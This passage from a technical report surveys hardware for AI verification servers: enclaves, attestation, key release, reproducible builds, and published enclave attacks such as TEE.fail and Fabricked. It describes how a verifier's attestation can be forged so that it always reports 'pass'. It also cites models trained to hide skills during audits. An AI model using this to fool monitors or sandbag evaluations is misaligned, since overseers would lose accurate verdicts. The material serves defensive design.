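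These tests measured performance on the assumption that the security holds, so they provide little evidence of how well the protection withstands an attack. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, also write that Blackwell keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the system encrypts covers only PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. Without independent confirmation, a builder should assume that data in a Blackwell GPU's memory is unencrypted, as it is in Hopper.

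Trusted I/O, another expected improvement, has been slow to arrive. It would let the GPU read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link. Programmers would no longer have to decide which data to encrypt before placing it in a shared staging buffer, a step where they can miss something. Gu and colleagues report that the Linux kernel gained its first support for Trusted I/O in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid still found the staging buffer in use on Blackwell that June. The main practical gain from Blackwell is therefore the encrypted NVLink. Buyers of any later generation should ask about memory encryption, the staging buffer and the links between GPUs, and look for independent tests.

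If verification can be slow, the verifier may be able to avoid NVLink. It could keep the weights in the confidential virtual machine's main memory and load a few layers at a time into a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second over the encrypted PCIe link, so loading a 1 TB model would take about 100 seconds, and one pass through the model could process a whole batch of answers. The server would need more than 1 TB of main memory but only one GPU.

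### Where the weights are unlocked

The verifier needs the weights in readable form, but only inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for confidential inference that a verifier can follow as well. The company encrypts the weights before storing them and gives the decryption key to a key management system, a server that uses or releases keys only under fixed rules. The enclave then obtains the key as follows:

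1. The enclave starts with a program that contains no secrets and copies in the encrypted weights.
2. It creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and sends the key server an attestation that includes the public key.
3. The key server checks that the attestation names an approved program.
4. It encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave recovers the decryption key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

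The host carries all these messages but cannot read the decryption key. If an administrator starts an altered program, the attestation changes and the key server does not release the key.

An altered verifier program that is denied the weights can still report "pass" for every answer without running the model. The company should therefore also protect the key that signs the verdicts, either by releasing it only to the approved program or by having that program create it inside the enclave, so that an altered program cannot sign false verdicts.

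Where the key server runs determines who can get around these rules. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, because it can often check attestations without extra software. But an intruder who takes over the company's main cloud account, or the provider itself, could edit the access rule and decrypt the stolen weights without touching the enclave. The company can remove this danger by running its own key server elsewhere, but it then has to write the attestation checks correctly and secure the connection.

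A third option is to run the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's top two security levels effectively require this. It is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose the key when they restart.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. This suits a verifier because it may run for weeks without a restart. They also warn about leaving retired programs on the approved list. If the company fixes a flaw in the verifier but leaves the old version approved, an intruder can start that version, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights.

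### A plain machine in a locked room

An ordinary computer can also serve as a verifier if the company isolates it well. It needs its own room, its own network and administrators who don't manage the inference servers. Records come in over a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Verdicts leave in a fixed format over a second one-way link. Staff bring in new weights and software by hand, and two people must approve each change.

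A remote intruder can reach a plain isolated machine only through the records it receives. If a malformed record let the intruder run code on the verifier, that code would have no interactive connection to anyone outside and could send information out only by changing the verdicts. The staff are the weak point, because an administrator can replace the checking program without changing any hardware signature. The company therefore has to trust the whole operating system and everyone who can enter the room.

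A plain isolated machine is the better choice when the owner controls the building and needs to convince only its own security team. An enclave mainly protects against the host's operator, who in this case is the owner. It would also add complicated software that the owner cannot fully inspect. Gu and colleagues found most of Nvidia's GPU protection closed and poorly documented. Intel and AMD also regularly publish security fixes for their enclaves, which staff would have to carry to an isolated machine by hand.

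A plain machine also gives a wider choice of hardware, including older GPUs without enclave support. The owner can buy the same GPUs that the inference servers use and run them in the same mode, which reduces numerical noise.

A plain isolated machine is a poor choice in a rented data centre, where strangers control access to the room. It also cannot prove to a customer or regulator which program it runs. An owner worried about dishonest staff can run an enclave on the isolated machine, so that a dishonest employee has to get past the colleagues who guard the room and also defeat the enclave.

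### When neither side trusts the other's chips

If two rival governments agreed to limit how they use AI and wanted to check each other's data centres, a locked room under one side's control would not convince the other. An enclave might not either, because its attestation depends on a chip maker that could be under pressure from its own government. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found no single technique that could establish enough trust in a chip against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could hide a malicious change in the chip's design, manufacturing or packaging, and no later patch would remove it.

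*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares ways to avoid trusting a chip maker. Several providers can repeat the same computation and settle any disagreement under agreed rules, which works as long as at least one of them is honest. Alternatively, the operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing its private data, but producing one for a large model takes a lot of computation.

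*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal, relies on controlling the traffic instead. An inspector installs an "interlock", a device that all traffic to and from the computers in the operator's data centre must pass through. The interlock records cryptographic commitments to the encrypted traffic. From time to time, the inspector picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well.

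An output that the permitted computation predicts well leaves little room for a hidden message, so an operator who secretly used the computers for a forbidden purpose would struggle to get the results out of the building. If the computation gives a token the probability *p*, the token can carry about −log₂ *p* bits that the computation does not explain. At a probability of 0.99, this is about 0.0145 bits, so 1,000 such tokens could hide fewer than 15 bits, compared with 1,000 bits at a probability of 0.5.

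Each side also needs to keep its secrets during the check. Under the proposal, the operator can repeat the computation inside an enclosure the inspector controls, the inspector can repeat it inside an enclosure the operator controls, or the operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof. The related design from MIRI goes further and requires that confidential data never leave the monitored site, even encrypted.

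*If you can't trust then verify* describes how such checks might work day to day. The operator stores each input on site for an agreed period. The inspector's home office requests audits thousands of times a day, identifying each output to be audited by its hash.

The interlock replaces the chip that both sides would otherwise have to trust, but each side still has to trust its own equipment. Like the network taps of Cankaya and colleagues, the interlock depends on physical inspection to rule out hidden links. It also needs a way to repeat the original computation closely. Neither design can find a secret data centre elsewhere. The taps make it hard to export the results of forbidden work but do not directly prevent the work. People can still hide messages in the prompts they send in, because no computation can predict what a user will write.

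The interlock proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no test results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys two alternatives. One is a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, which still needs research and development, according to the survey. The other is an extra processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, that records the chip's work. With either alternative, the two sides again have to find hardware they both trust.

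### Matching the hardware to the attacker

The table assumes that the builder has already protected the log and the random draw, since no choice of hardware can correct false records.

| Main attacker | Model size | Who must believe the verdict | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder on the inference servers | Any | The owner's security team | Plain isolated machine in the owner's building |
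| The owner's own administrators | Any | The owner's security team | Isolated machine with an enclave; a Nitro Enclave for a small model if the owner trusts Amazon |
| Cloud operator | Up to about 70 billion parameters, if slow checks are acceptable | Customers or an outside auditor | Confidential virtual machine on a CPU; SGX if the software is simple enough |
| Cloud operator | Fits on one GPU | Customers or an outside auditor | Hopper or Blackwell GPU with a confidential virtual machine |
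| Cloud operator | Needs several GPUs | Customers or an outside auditor | Blackwell with encrypted NVLink, or one protected GPU that loads the model in parts |
| Person with physical access | Any | The owner's security team | Isolated machines in separately guarded buildings, with enclaves as an extra barrier |
| Rival government that may have tampered with the chips | Any | Both governments | Interlock with random challenges, once someone has built and tested one |

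## Proving which program is running

A security team whose verifier runs in an enclave still sees only messages arriving over a network. A report of "no tampering found" could come from the approved program, an altered copy or an ordinary computer imitating an enclave. Remote attestation lets the team tell these apart before it accepts a verdict or hands over keys. During attestation, the enclave communicates with an attestation checker, usually a small program that the team runs on its own machine.

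### The exchange, step by step

On Intel TDX, the exchange could run as follows:

1. The checker generates a long random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the verifier.
2. The verifier's program creates a pair of keys inside the enclave and keeps the private key there. It then hashes the public key together with the nonce.
3. The program requests a report from the processor and supplies this hash. As *PAL*M* (2026) describes, the report covers the measurement of the virtual machine, the measurement of Intel's own TDX module and any data that the program supplied.
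4. A small enclave on the host, which exists for this purpose, signs the report. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, explain that an Intel certificate covers the signing key, so the signature leads back to Intel.
5. The verifier sends the signed statement and its public key to the checker.

The checker follows the chain of certificates from the signature up to its own copy of Intel's root certificate and checks whether Intel has revoked any of them. It confirms that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off, since debugging gives the host access to the enclave's memory. It computes its own hash of the nonce and the public key and compares the result with the value in the statement. Last, it compares the measurement with the one it expects.

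If everything matches, the checker can send secrets encrypted with the public key, and the team can accept verdicts the program signs. A real system would use separate keys for encryption and signing and include a hash of both public keys in the statement.

Builders can easily overlook the need to tie the attestation to the verifier's public key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that attestation establishes the properties of some environment, and that a further step has to tie those properties to the endpoint that receives the data. Without that step, an administrator could pass the checker's request to the real verifier and return its genuine statement with their own public key attached. The checker would then use that public key to encrypt the key that unlocks the model's weights, and the administrator could decrypt it.

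Each test prevents a different failure:

| Omitted step | Failure it allows |
|---|---|
| Fresh nonce | An attacker reuses an old statement, perhaps from before a break-in |
| Public key in the statement | An attacker forwards a genuine statement and receives the secrets |
| Signature chain | Anyone can write a statement containing the right hash |
| Revocation status | A stolen signing key still works after the manufacturer has cancelled it |
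| Firmware version | An enclave with a known flaw passes, although a repair exists |
| Debugging and other settings | The host reads or changes the memory of an approved program |
| Expected hash | A genuine enclave passes whatever program it runs |
| GPU statement | The checking program is genuine, but the model runs on an unprotected GPU |

Skilled teams leave steps out. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes an audit of a Meta service that summarises WhatsApp messages inside AMD and Nvidia enclaves. The auditors found 28 issues before launch, eight of them high-severity. One was that the enclave's statement lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could save its statement and connection keys, then run a fake server anywhere and present the old statement indefinitely. Meta now includes a random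 value from the user's connection in every statement.

The service checked the firmware's patch level but relied on the number that the firmware itself reported, so old firmware under an attacker's control could report a newer number. Meta now compares the number with a certificate signed by AMD. The full audit report, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), also lists AMD security settings that the app failed to enforce. Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues, partly resolved four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

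A fresh and correctly signed statement can still come from the wrong machine. In a relay attack, someone forwards the checker's request to a genuine enclave elsewhere, perhaps in a building where they can open the server and attack the chip. *PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relays between two programs that should share a machine. Each program derives a key from the machine it runs on. One program sends a nonce, the other returns it encrypted, and decryption fails if they are on different machines. More simply, a company with a few verifiers can list the identities of the processors in its own guarded rooms and reject statements from any others.

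### Tying the GPU to the CPU

Intel's statement does not cover the GPU, so a verifier that uses one needs a second statement from Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia fuses a secret into each GPU. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key it uses to sign its statements. If the firmware is altered, the GPU derives a different key.

The program in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report. According to Schambach and colleagues, the program then verifies the certificates and uses an Nvidia service to check whether any have been revoked. It uses the driver and firmware versions in the report to look up Nvidia's list of correct measurements, then compares each measurement in the report with the one on the list.

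Valid statements from a CPU and a GPU do not prove that the two work together. Suppose an administrator has one server with GPU protection switched on and another with it off. If the checker checks each statement separately, the administrator can send the CPU statement from the unprotected server and the GPU statement from the protected one. Both signatures are genuine, but the unprotected server's host can still alter the model's results on their way back from the GPU.

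To prevent this, the measured program should test the GPU it is actually connected to and include the result in its own statement. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, a 2026 design for rented computers, places the GPU report in the user-data field of the Intel statement, so one signature covers both. That field holds only 64 bytes, so a builder would fill it with a hash of the nonce, the public key and the GPU report, and send the report alongside the statement. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, also includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report that starts from the CPU. A verifier with eight GPUs needs all eight reports in the hash, because a single unprotected GPU could change the verdict.

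### From a hash to source code

The hash identifies the program but doesn't describe what it does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code and show that this source produced the program in the enclave.

Ordinary compilation makes that second task difficult. Compilers and packaging tools often record in their output the time, the name of the working folder or the order in which the disk listed the files, so two honest engineers can compile the same source and get different bytes, and therefore different hashes. A reviewer cannot tell whether the mismatch comes from a timestamp or a back door.

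A reproducible build removes the differences between builds of the same source code. The developers fix the version of every tool and library, set all timestamps to one agreed date, sort the files and build in a standard folder. Anyone who repeats these steps should get identical bytes, so an auditor can compute the expected measurement without trusting the company's build server.

For a confidential virtual machine, the recipe has to cover the whole disk image, including the operating system. Trail of Bits reported that Meta had made progress towards this but had not fully achieved it. NCC Group (2025), which examined the same service, wrote that complete transparency would require every file to be open-source and covered by attestation. No verifier that uses Nvidia's closed software can meet that standard. The verifier's builders can record the hash of the software they received and check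 that it stays the same, but they have to trust its contents.

The checker also needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash. If the hash comes directly from the company, the company can approve one version in public and send a different hash to a single auditor. To make this detectable, the company enters the hash of every release in a transparency log, which is a public Merkle tree, and the checker accepts a measurement only if it comes with an inclusion proof. The company can still publish a bad release, but the log keeps a permanent record of it that anyone can inspect.

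As with the log of answers, outside organisations should sign the roots, so that the operator cannot show different trees to different people. Somebody also has to examine new entries, because a malicious release can have a valid inclusion proof.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. Apple introduced the system in *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), with the aim that nobody but the user, not even Apple, could read the data. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software images of every production release and list them in an append-only log. The user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running software listed in that log.

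According to a copy of Apple's announcement on the ComputerBase forum, the device enforces the rule by encrypting each request's key so that only servers with a listed measurement can recover it. A server running unlisted software cannot read the data it receives. A verifier's key server could apply the same rule to the weights.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log, download each release and start it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple has published source code for certain key components. SecurityWeek reported that these include the code that validates attestations and the code that enforces the log on devices. Researchers can confirm that the published software matches the log, but they have to study components without published source code as compiled machine code, which takes much more effort.

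In 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that would suit a verifier. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every machine in the fleet, which makes it harder to add altered hardware unnoticed. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key is not enough to forge it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

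Publishing code has already helped an outside researcher find a flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the published start-up code of Apple's Private Cloud Compute let an attacker write files with full administrator rights. The researcher found the flaw with Apple's own tools, and Apple paid a $150,000 reward. Attestation could not have revealed the flaw, because Apple had approved the faulty code.

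### Tampering in the compiler

Reviewers may read every line of the verifier's source, reproduce the build and still end up with a back door. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually build each new version with an older one. Applied to a verifier, Thompson's attack would work as follows:

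1. The attacker adds a routine to the compiler that recognises the verifier's comparison code and makes it always report a match.
2. The attacker adds a second routine that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both routines into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it and deletes both routines from the source.

The compiler's source code is now clean, but the installed compiler puts both routines back whenever someone uses it to rebuild the compiler. A reproducible build does not expose the attack, since everyone who uses the tampered compiler gets the same tampered verifier.

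In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a test called diverse double-compiling, which checks whether a compiler matches its source code. To test the compiler they use, A, the developers also need an unrelated compiler, B.

1. They compile A's source with B. The resulting program should behave like A, although its bytes differ because B translates the source differently.
2. They use that program to compile A's source a second time.
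3. They compile A's source with A itself and compare the two results.

If A has no hidden routines, the two results should be identical, because two programs with the same behaviour have compiled the same source. If A contains Thompson's routines, the results differ, because only the one A produced includes them.

B only has to compile A's source correctly, without a hidden routine aimed at A, which is more likely if different people wrote the two compilers. The test also needs compilation to be reproducible, and a mismatch may have an innocent cause. Reviewers still have to read A's source, since a back door written there would appear in both results. Outsiders cannot apply the test to a closed compiler, which is another reason to rely on closed GPU software for as little of the verdict as possible.

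### Attestable Audits

Attestation can cover a whole safety test as well as a single program. The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues hides the developer's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. It has three stages. In each, an enclave first starts from a published image, creates a key pair and attests to the public key. The other parties check this attestation before they encrypt anything for the enclave.

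To prepare the model, the developer sends it in encrypted form to the enclave, which decrypts and quantises it. Quantising means storing each parameter with fewer bits, which lets a model fit in a small enclave. The enclave hashes the original and the quantised model and signs the two hashes together. It returns the quantised model to the developer in encrypted form, and the signed hashes go into a transparency log so that anyone can confirm that the quantised model came from the original. A developer whose model already fits can skip this stage.

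**Running the audit.** The developer sends the quantised model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area from which the code cannot interfere with the attestation. The enclave computes one hash of the model and another of the test code and questions together. According to the written description, it then signs a statement that binds both hashes to the final score and publishes the statement in the log.

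The printed pseudocode for this stage signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately, so a dishonest publisher could attach an invented score to a genuine statement. Anyone who builds the protocol should include the score in the signed data, and a verification server should likewise include its verdict. Schnabl and colleagues also left out protection against replayed statements to keep the description short, so a real system has to add it.

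To serve users, a third enclave downloads the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation. It loads the developer's model, hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the logged one. The user sends an encrypted prompt, and the enclave returns the answer with a signed statement containing the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A user who receives a harmful answer can later show a regulator which model produced it.

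Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, quantised to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (which tests whether the model gives toxic replies). For comparison, they also ran the same quantised model without an enclave and the unquantised 16-bit version on a GPU.

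| Benchmark | 4-bit model in the enclave | 4-bit model without an enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum, similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave made little difference. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two columns to randomness in how the model picks its words. With 500 questions, chance alone can move an accuracy of about 50 percent by some 4 points either way. The larger gap to the GPU version comes from the lower precision and a different limit on text length. Badly formatted replies also contributed, since the enclave's accuracy on MMLU rises to 57.4 percent if only readable answers count. The toxicity scores of 2.4 and 2.6 percent differ by one reply in 500, which is far too small a difference to show which model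 is safer.

The results show that the protocol works for a small model, although the CPU-only prototype was slow and cost about 22 times as much per token as the GPU. They also show a weakness in the first stage. The signed statement proves that the small model came from the large one, but users may receive the large one, whose score can differ by several points. Whenever the hardware allows it, the auditor should test the version that users get.

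### What attestation leaves open

The measurement covers only what the hardware hashed, and a system may load other things as it starts. In the WhatsApp service, Trail of Bits found a settings file that the enclave read after the measurement. An insider could have used it to load malicious code without changing the attestation. The host could also have supplied a false description of the computer's hardware, including fake devices with access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the hardware description as part of the measured start-up. The builder of a verifier should list every file, setting and device that the host can supply, and the enclave has to measure each one or treat it as hostile.

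Someone may also change the program after the launch. Schambach and colleagues describe how an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many servers, can open a command session inside a running confidential virtual machine. The launch measurement stays the same, so repeating the attestation does not reveal the intrusion. Their remedy is a measured component in the operating system that hashes the application itself. The application gets its keys only if that hash is correct, and the operating system blocks attempts to copy its memory. A verifier can avoid much of the problem by leaving out remote login.

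Attestation does not detect false inputs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attesting the scores that an AI model gives to applications for research funding. The funding agency hashes each application on arrival and again after removing hidden text, which might contain instructions to the model. The enclave hashes the full input and the output, then signs all the hashes together with the score, the measurement and the time. An auditor can detect changes made after the first hash, but if someone alters the application before that, every later check succeeds. Likewise, attestation would not reveal that a verifier had read a falsified log.

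Bicakci's signed record would make a good template for a verdict. The verdict could contain the root of the log, the hashes of the sampled answers and the reference model, the time and the result. The design also includes a public list of approved hashes. Bicakci recommends that an independent body maintain it, because an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest. The proposal has not been implemented, so it provides no evidence on how often honest applications would have problems.

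Jin and colleagues attested a content filter whose signed statement includes a hash of the prompt and the response. The check failed in all 100 trials where they changed one byte of the statement and in all 100 where they altered the response. But the statement proves only which program made the call, not which model answered, because their test agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The developer's private agent also enters the enclave after the measurement. If a flaw in the measured program let the agent run commands there, the agent could bypass the filter, so they suggest accepting agents only as text prompts.

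Finally, a model may behave differently when tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite van der Weij and colleagues, who trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Such a model has the same hash during the audit and afterwards, so its attested score would be genuine but would still mislead the regulator. A verifier that re-runs samples of live traffic does not depend on artificial test questions, but it cannot detect this deception either, because the re-run reproduces whatever the approved model does.

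## How enclaves have been broken and what can be done

Every attestation depends on a signing key inside a processor. Researchers have extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers and have made AMD servers sign false statements without extracting any key.

An attack on an enclave can compromise a verifier's secrecy, correct execution or attestation. If secrecy fails, the attacker can read the logged answers and perhaps the weights, but the verdicts are still right. If execution fails, the attacker can change a verdict from "fail" to "pass" on the compromised machine. A stolen attestation key is worse, because the attacker can then run a fake verifier that others accept as the real one.

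Suppose a dishonest administrator has such a key. They write a program that reports "no tampering found" for every batch and run it on an ordinary computer. They sign a statement that combines the approved program's measurement with the false program's public key. The attestation checker finds a valid chain of signatures, a fresh nonce and the expected measurement, so the key server releases the weights and the security team accepts the verdicts. The real verifier can be off the whole time. A working verifier would also report "no tampering found" for almost every batch, so the reports don't reveal the substitution.

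### TEE.fail and the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company published *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), an attack on servers with DDR5 memory, the type in current machines. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and exposes the traffic between them. They built it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack that used equipment costing about $170,000.

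The interposer captures only ciphertext, but Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. If a verifier keeps its latest verdict at one address, an observer cannot read the word "pass" but can recognise when its ciphertext reappears and when it changes. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption that did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave it up to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

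Repeated ciphertext can reveal a secret key. A signing program looks up values in a small table, and the key determines which ones. An observer who recognises the encrypted entries can follow the lookups and reconstruct the key. Observing a single signing operation was enough to extract an Intel attestation key.

The key came from a small Intel enclave that certifies the signing keys for both SGX and TDX. With it, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and produce valid-looking statements about any program, on any computer. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a checker that tested its firmware version would have accepted it.

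The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which an operator who owns the machine already has. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes.

An attacker who can forge a CPU attestation can also defeat Nvidia's GPU protection. The researchers presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and ran two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, outside any enclave while attestation passed. The usual defence against such a swap is to include a GPU report in the CPU attestation, but this doesn't help when the attacker can sign an attestation for a program that isn't running.

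On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys directly from a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but not the traffic on the memory bus. The attacked code came from the widely used OpenSSL library and takes the same time whatever the key is, which defeats attackers who time the computation but not those who recognise ciphertext. An attacker could try the same approach on the key that signs a verifier's verdicts, without attacking the attestation key.

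The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain for private contracts. All its validating machines kept the same master key in their enclaves, so the researchers obtained the key for the whole network by breaking one machine. A company with several verifiers should therefore give each one its own signing key.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on older DDR4 memory became public a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap, from the same two universities as TEE.fail, only observes memory traffic. Intel says it builds a dictionary by matching repeated ciphertext to known data. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, uses a module that redirects memory addresses, which lets an attacker read protected data, overwrite it or restore an old copy. An attacker could use this to steal a verifier's keys and make it sign a false verdict.

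The module costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and behaves normally until its owner flips a switch. According to SecurityWeek, some of the same researchers showed an attack called BadRAM in 2024 using $10 of equipment, and Intel and AMD responded with firmware defences. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk about both attacks, explains that Battering RAM defeats these defences by redirecting addresses while the machine is running.

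Some newer Intel processors have a memory mode that uses cryptography to check whether data has been changed. Intel says this mode gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But the TEE.fail attack only needs to read the memory, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the same processors as affected.

### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD do not promise to stop any of these physical attacks. Intel has said since 2021 that its server memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It has declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

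It may not be possible to fix existing Intel processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that updates to a processor's microcode, its lowest level of software, cannot change the encryption engine. Buyers should assume that these processors will remain vulnerable to the attack for as long as they are in use.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on AMD's security processor. The company released updates in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

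Nvidia's threat model includes some physical attacks. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may tap the link between CPU and GPU, replace the GPU's firmware or pull the card out of the server. It excludes only sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip package. But the GPU depends on a CPU enclave, so a tap on the CPU's memory can defeat the whole system. A builder therefore has to read the threat model of every component and plan for the weakest.

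Schneier on Security objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The chip makers stated the limit in their technical documents, but many customers use enclaves so they don't have to trust the operator, who usually controls the building.

### Fabricked: an attack through software alone

An attacker without physical access to the machine may still be able to forge its attestation. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, USENIX Security 2026) describes an attack that broke AMD's SEV-SNP with software alone. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, the motherboard's start-up firmware, but SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls both.

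SEV-SNP relies on a small security processor inside the chip, which signs attestations and sets up a table recording the owner of each block of memory. The hardware checks this table to stop the host from writing to a confidential virtual machine's memory. At start-up, the security processor writes the table's first entries over the chip's internal network, Infinity Fabric. Untrusted firmware sets some of the routes on that network. Schlüter and colleagues changed the routes so that the entries never reached memory. SEV-SNP still started normally, but the host controlled the table.

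They used this control in two ways. In one attack, the host turns on debugging after the virtual machine has passed attestation, and can then read and change all its memory. The debugging setting is in encrypted memory, so the host has to overwrite it blindly, with a 50 percent chance of success each time. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine cannot detect the failed attempts, and a checker that had already confirmed debugging was off would see no sign of the change.

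In the other attack, the host saves the encrypted measurement of an approved program and later writes it over the measurement of an altered one. The security processor then signs a statement containing the approved measurement. The attack worked every time. An attacker could use it on a verifier's real machine to run a program that always reports "pass" and have it attest as the real checking program.

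The researchers tested only their own Zen 5 server, because cloud providers restrict changes to firmware on rented machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which cover three generations of processors. AMD released these fixes between November 26 and December 15, 2025. When it published the bulletin on April 14, 2026, one embedded product line still had no fix.

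AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10, counting a severe loss of integrity but no loss of secrecy, although the researchers could read protected memory. A company that rushes only fixes for flaws rated 7 or higher would have delayed this one, even though the flaw can make every verdict from a verification server worthless.

The researchers told AMD about the flaw on August 3, 2025, more than eight months before the public learned of it. They point out that such delays are awkward because cloud providers must hear about a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the fix, but the provider may be the attacker.

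### Other attacks from the host

Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* describes another flaw, which AMD disclosed in October 2025. It let an administrator write to the same ownership table during start-up, and it affected the same three generations as Fabricked.

In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde describe another attack through Infinity Fabric. Their hypervisor causes the security processor to write to the chip's own control settings, which the hypervisor is not allowed to change directly. This switches off a protection that keeps devices out of confidential virtual machines. On Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, they forged attestations and switched on debugging in 1 to 25 milliseconds, and the attack succeeded every time. They regard both attacks as examples of a systemic weakness, in which an untrusted host can reconfigure the network inside the chip. AMD (2026) published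 fixes in May.

Another weakness comes from simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) conclude that leaving it on undermines SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. A verifier doesn't need the extra speed multithreading provides, so its owner can turn it off. AMD's attestation covers the policy on multithreading, which lets the checker reject a machine that allows it.

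Intel's TDX has also had serious flaws. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on private credentials, cites an attack that gave a malicious hypervisor read and write access to TDX virtual machines. No equivalent of Fabricked is known for TDX, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Schlüter and colleagues could not test Intel's processors because the relevant checks are secret and undocumented. They mention that Google's Project Zero considered malicious start-up firmware in a review and found no weakness, but also named the lack of source code and specifications as a problem.

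### GPU enclaves

A flaw in the CPU enclave also exposes the GPU, because the confidential virtual machine controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested Nvidia's protection on a server with an AMD EPYC 9634 processor, part of the 9004 series that AMD later listed in its Fabricked bulletin. An intruder who broke into the virtual machine on an unpatched server of this kind could reach the GPU without finding a flaw in Nvidia's hardware.

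Gu and colleagues also list published attacks on the GPUs themselves, including code injection and leaks between programs that share a GPU. The attacker usually needs direct access to the victim's GPU, so a verifier should have its GPU to itself.

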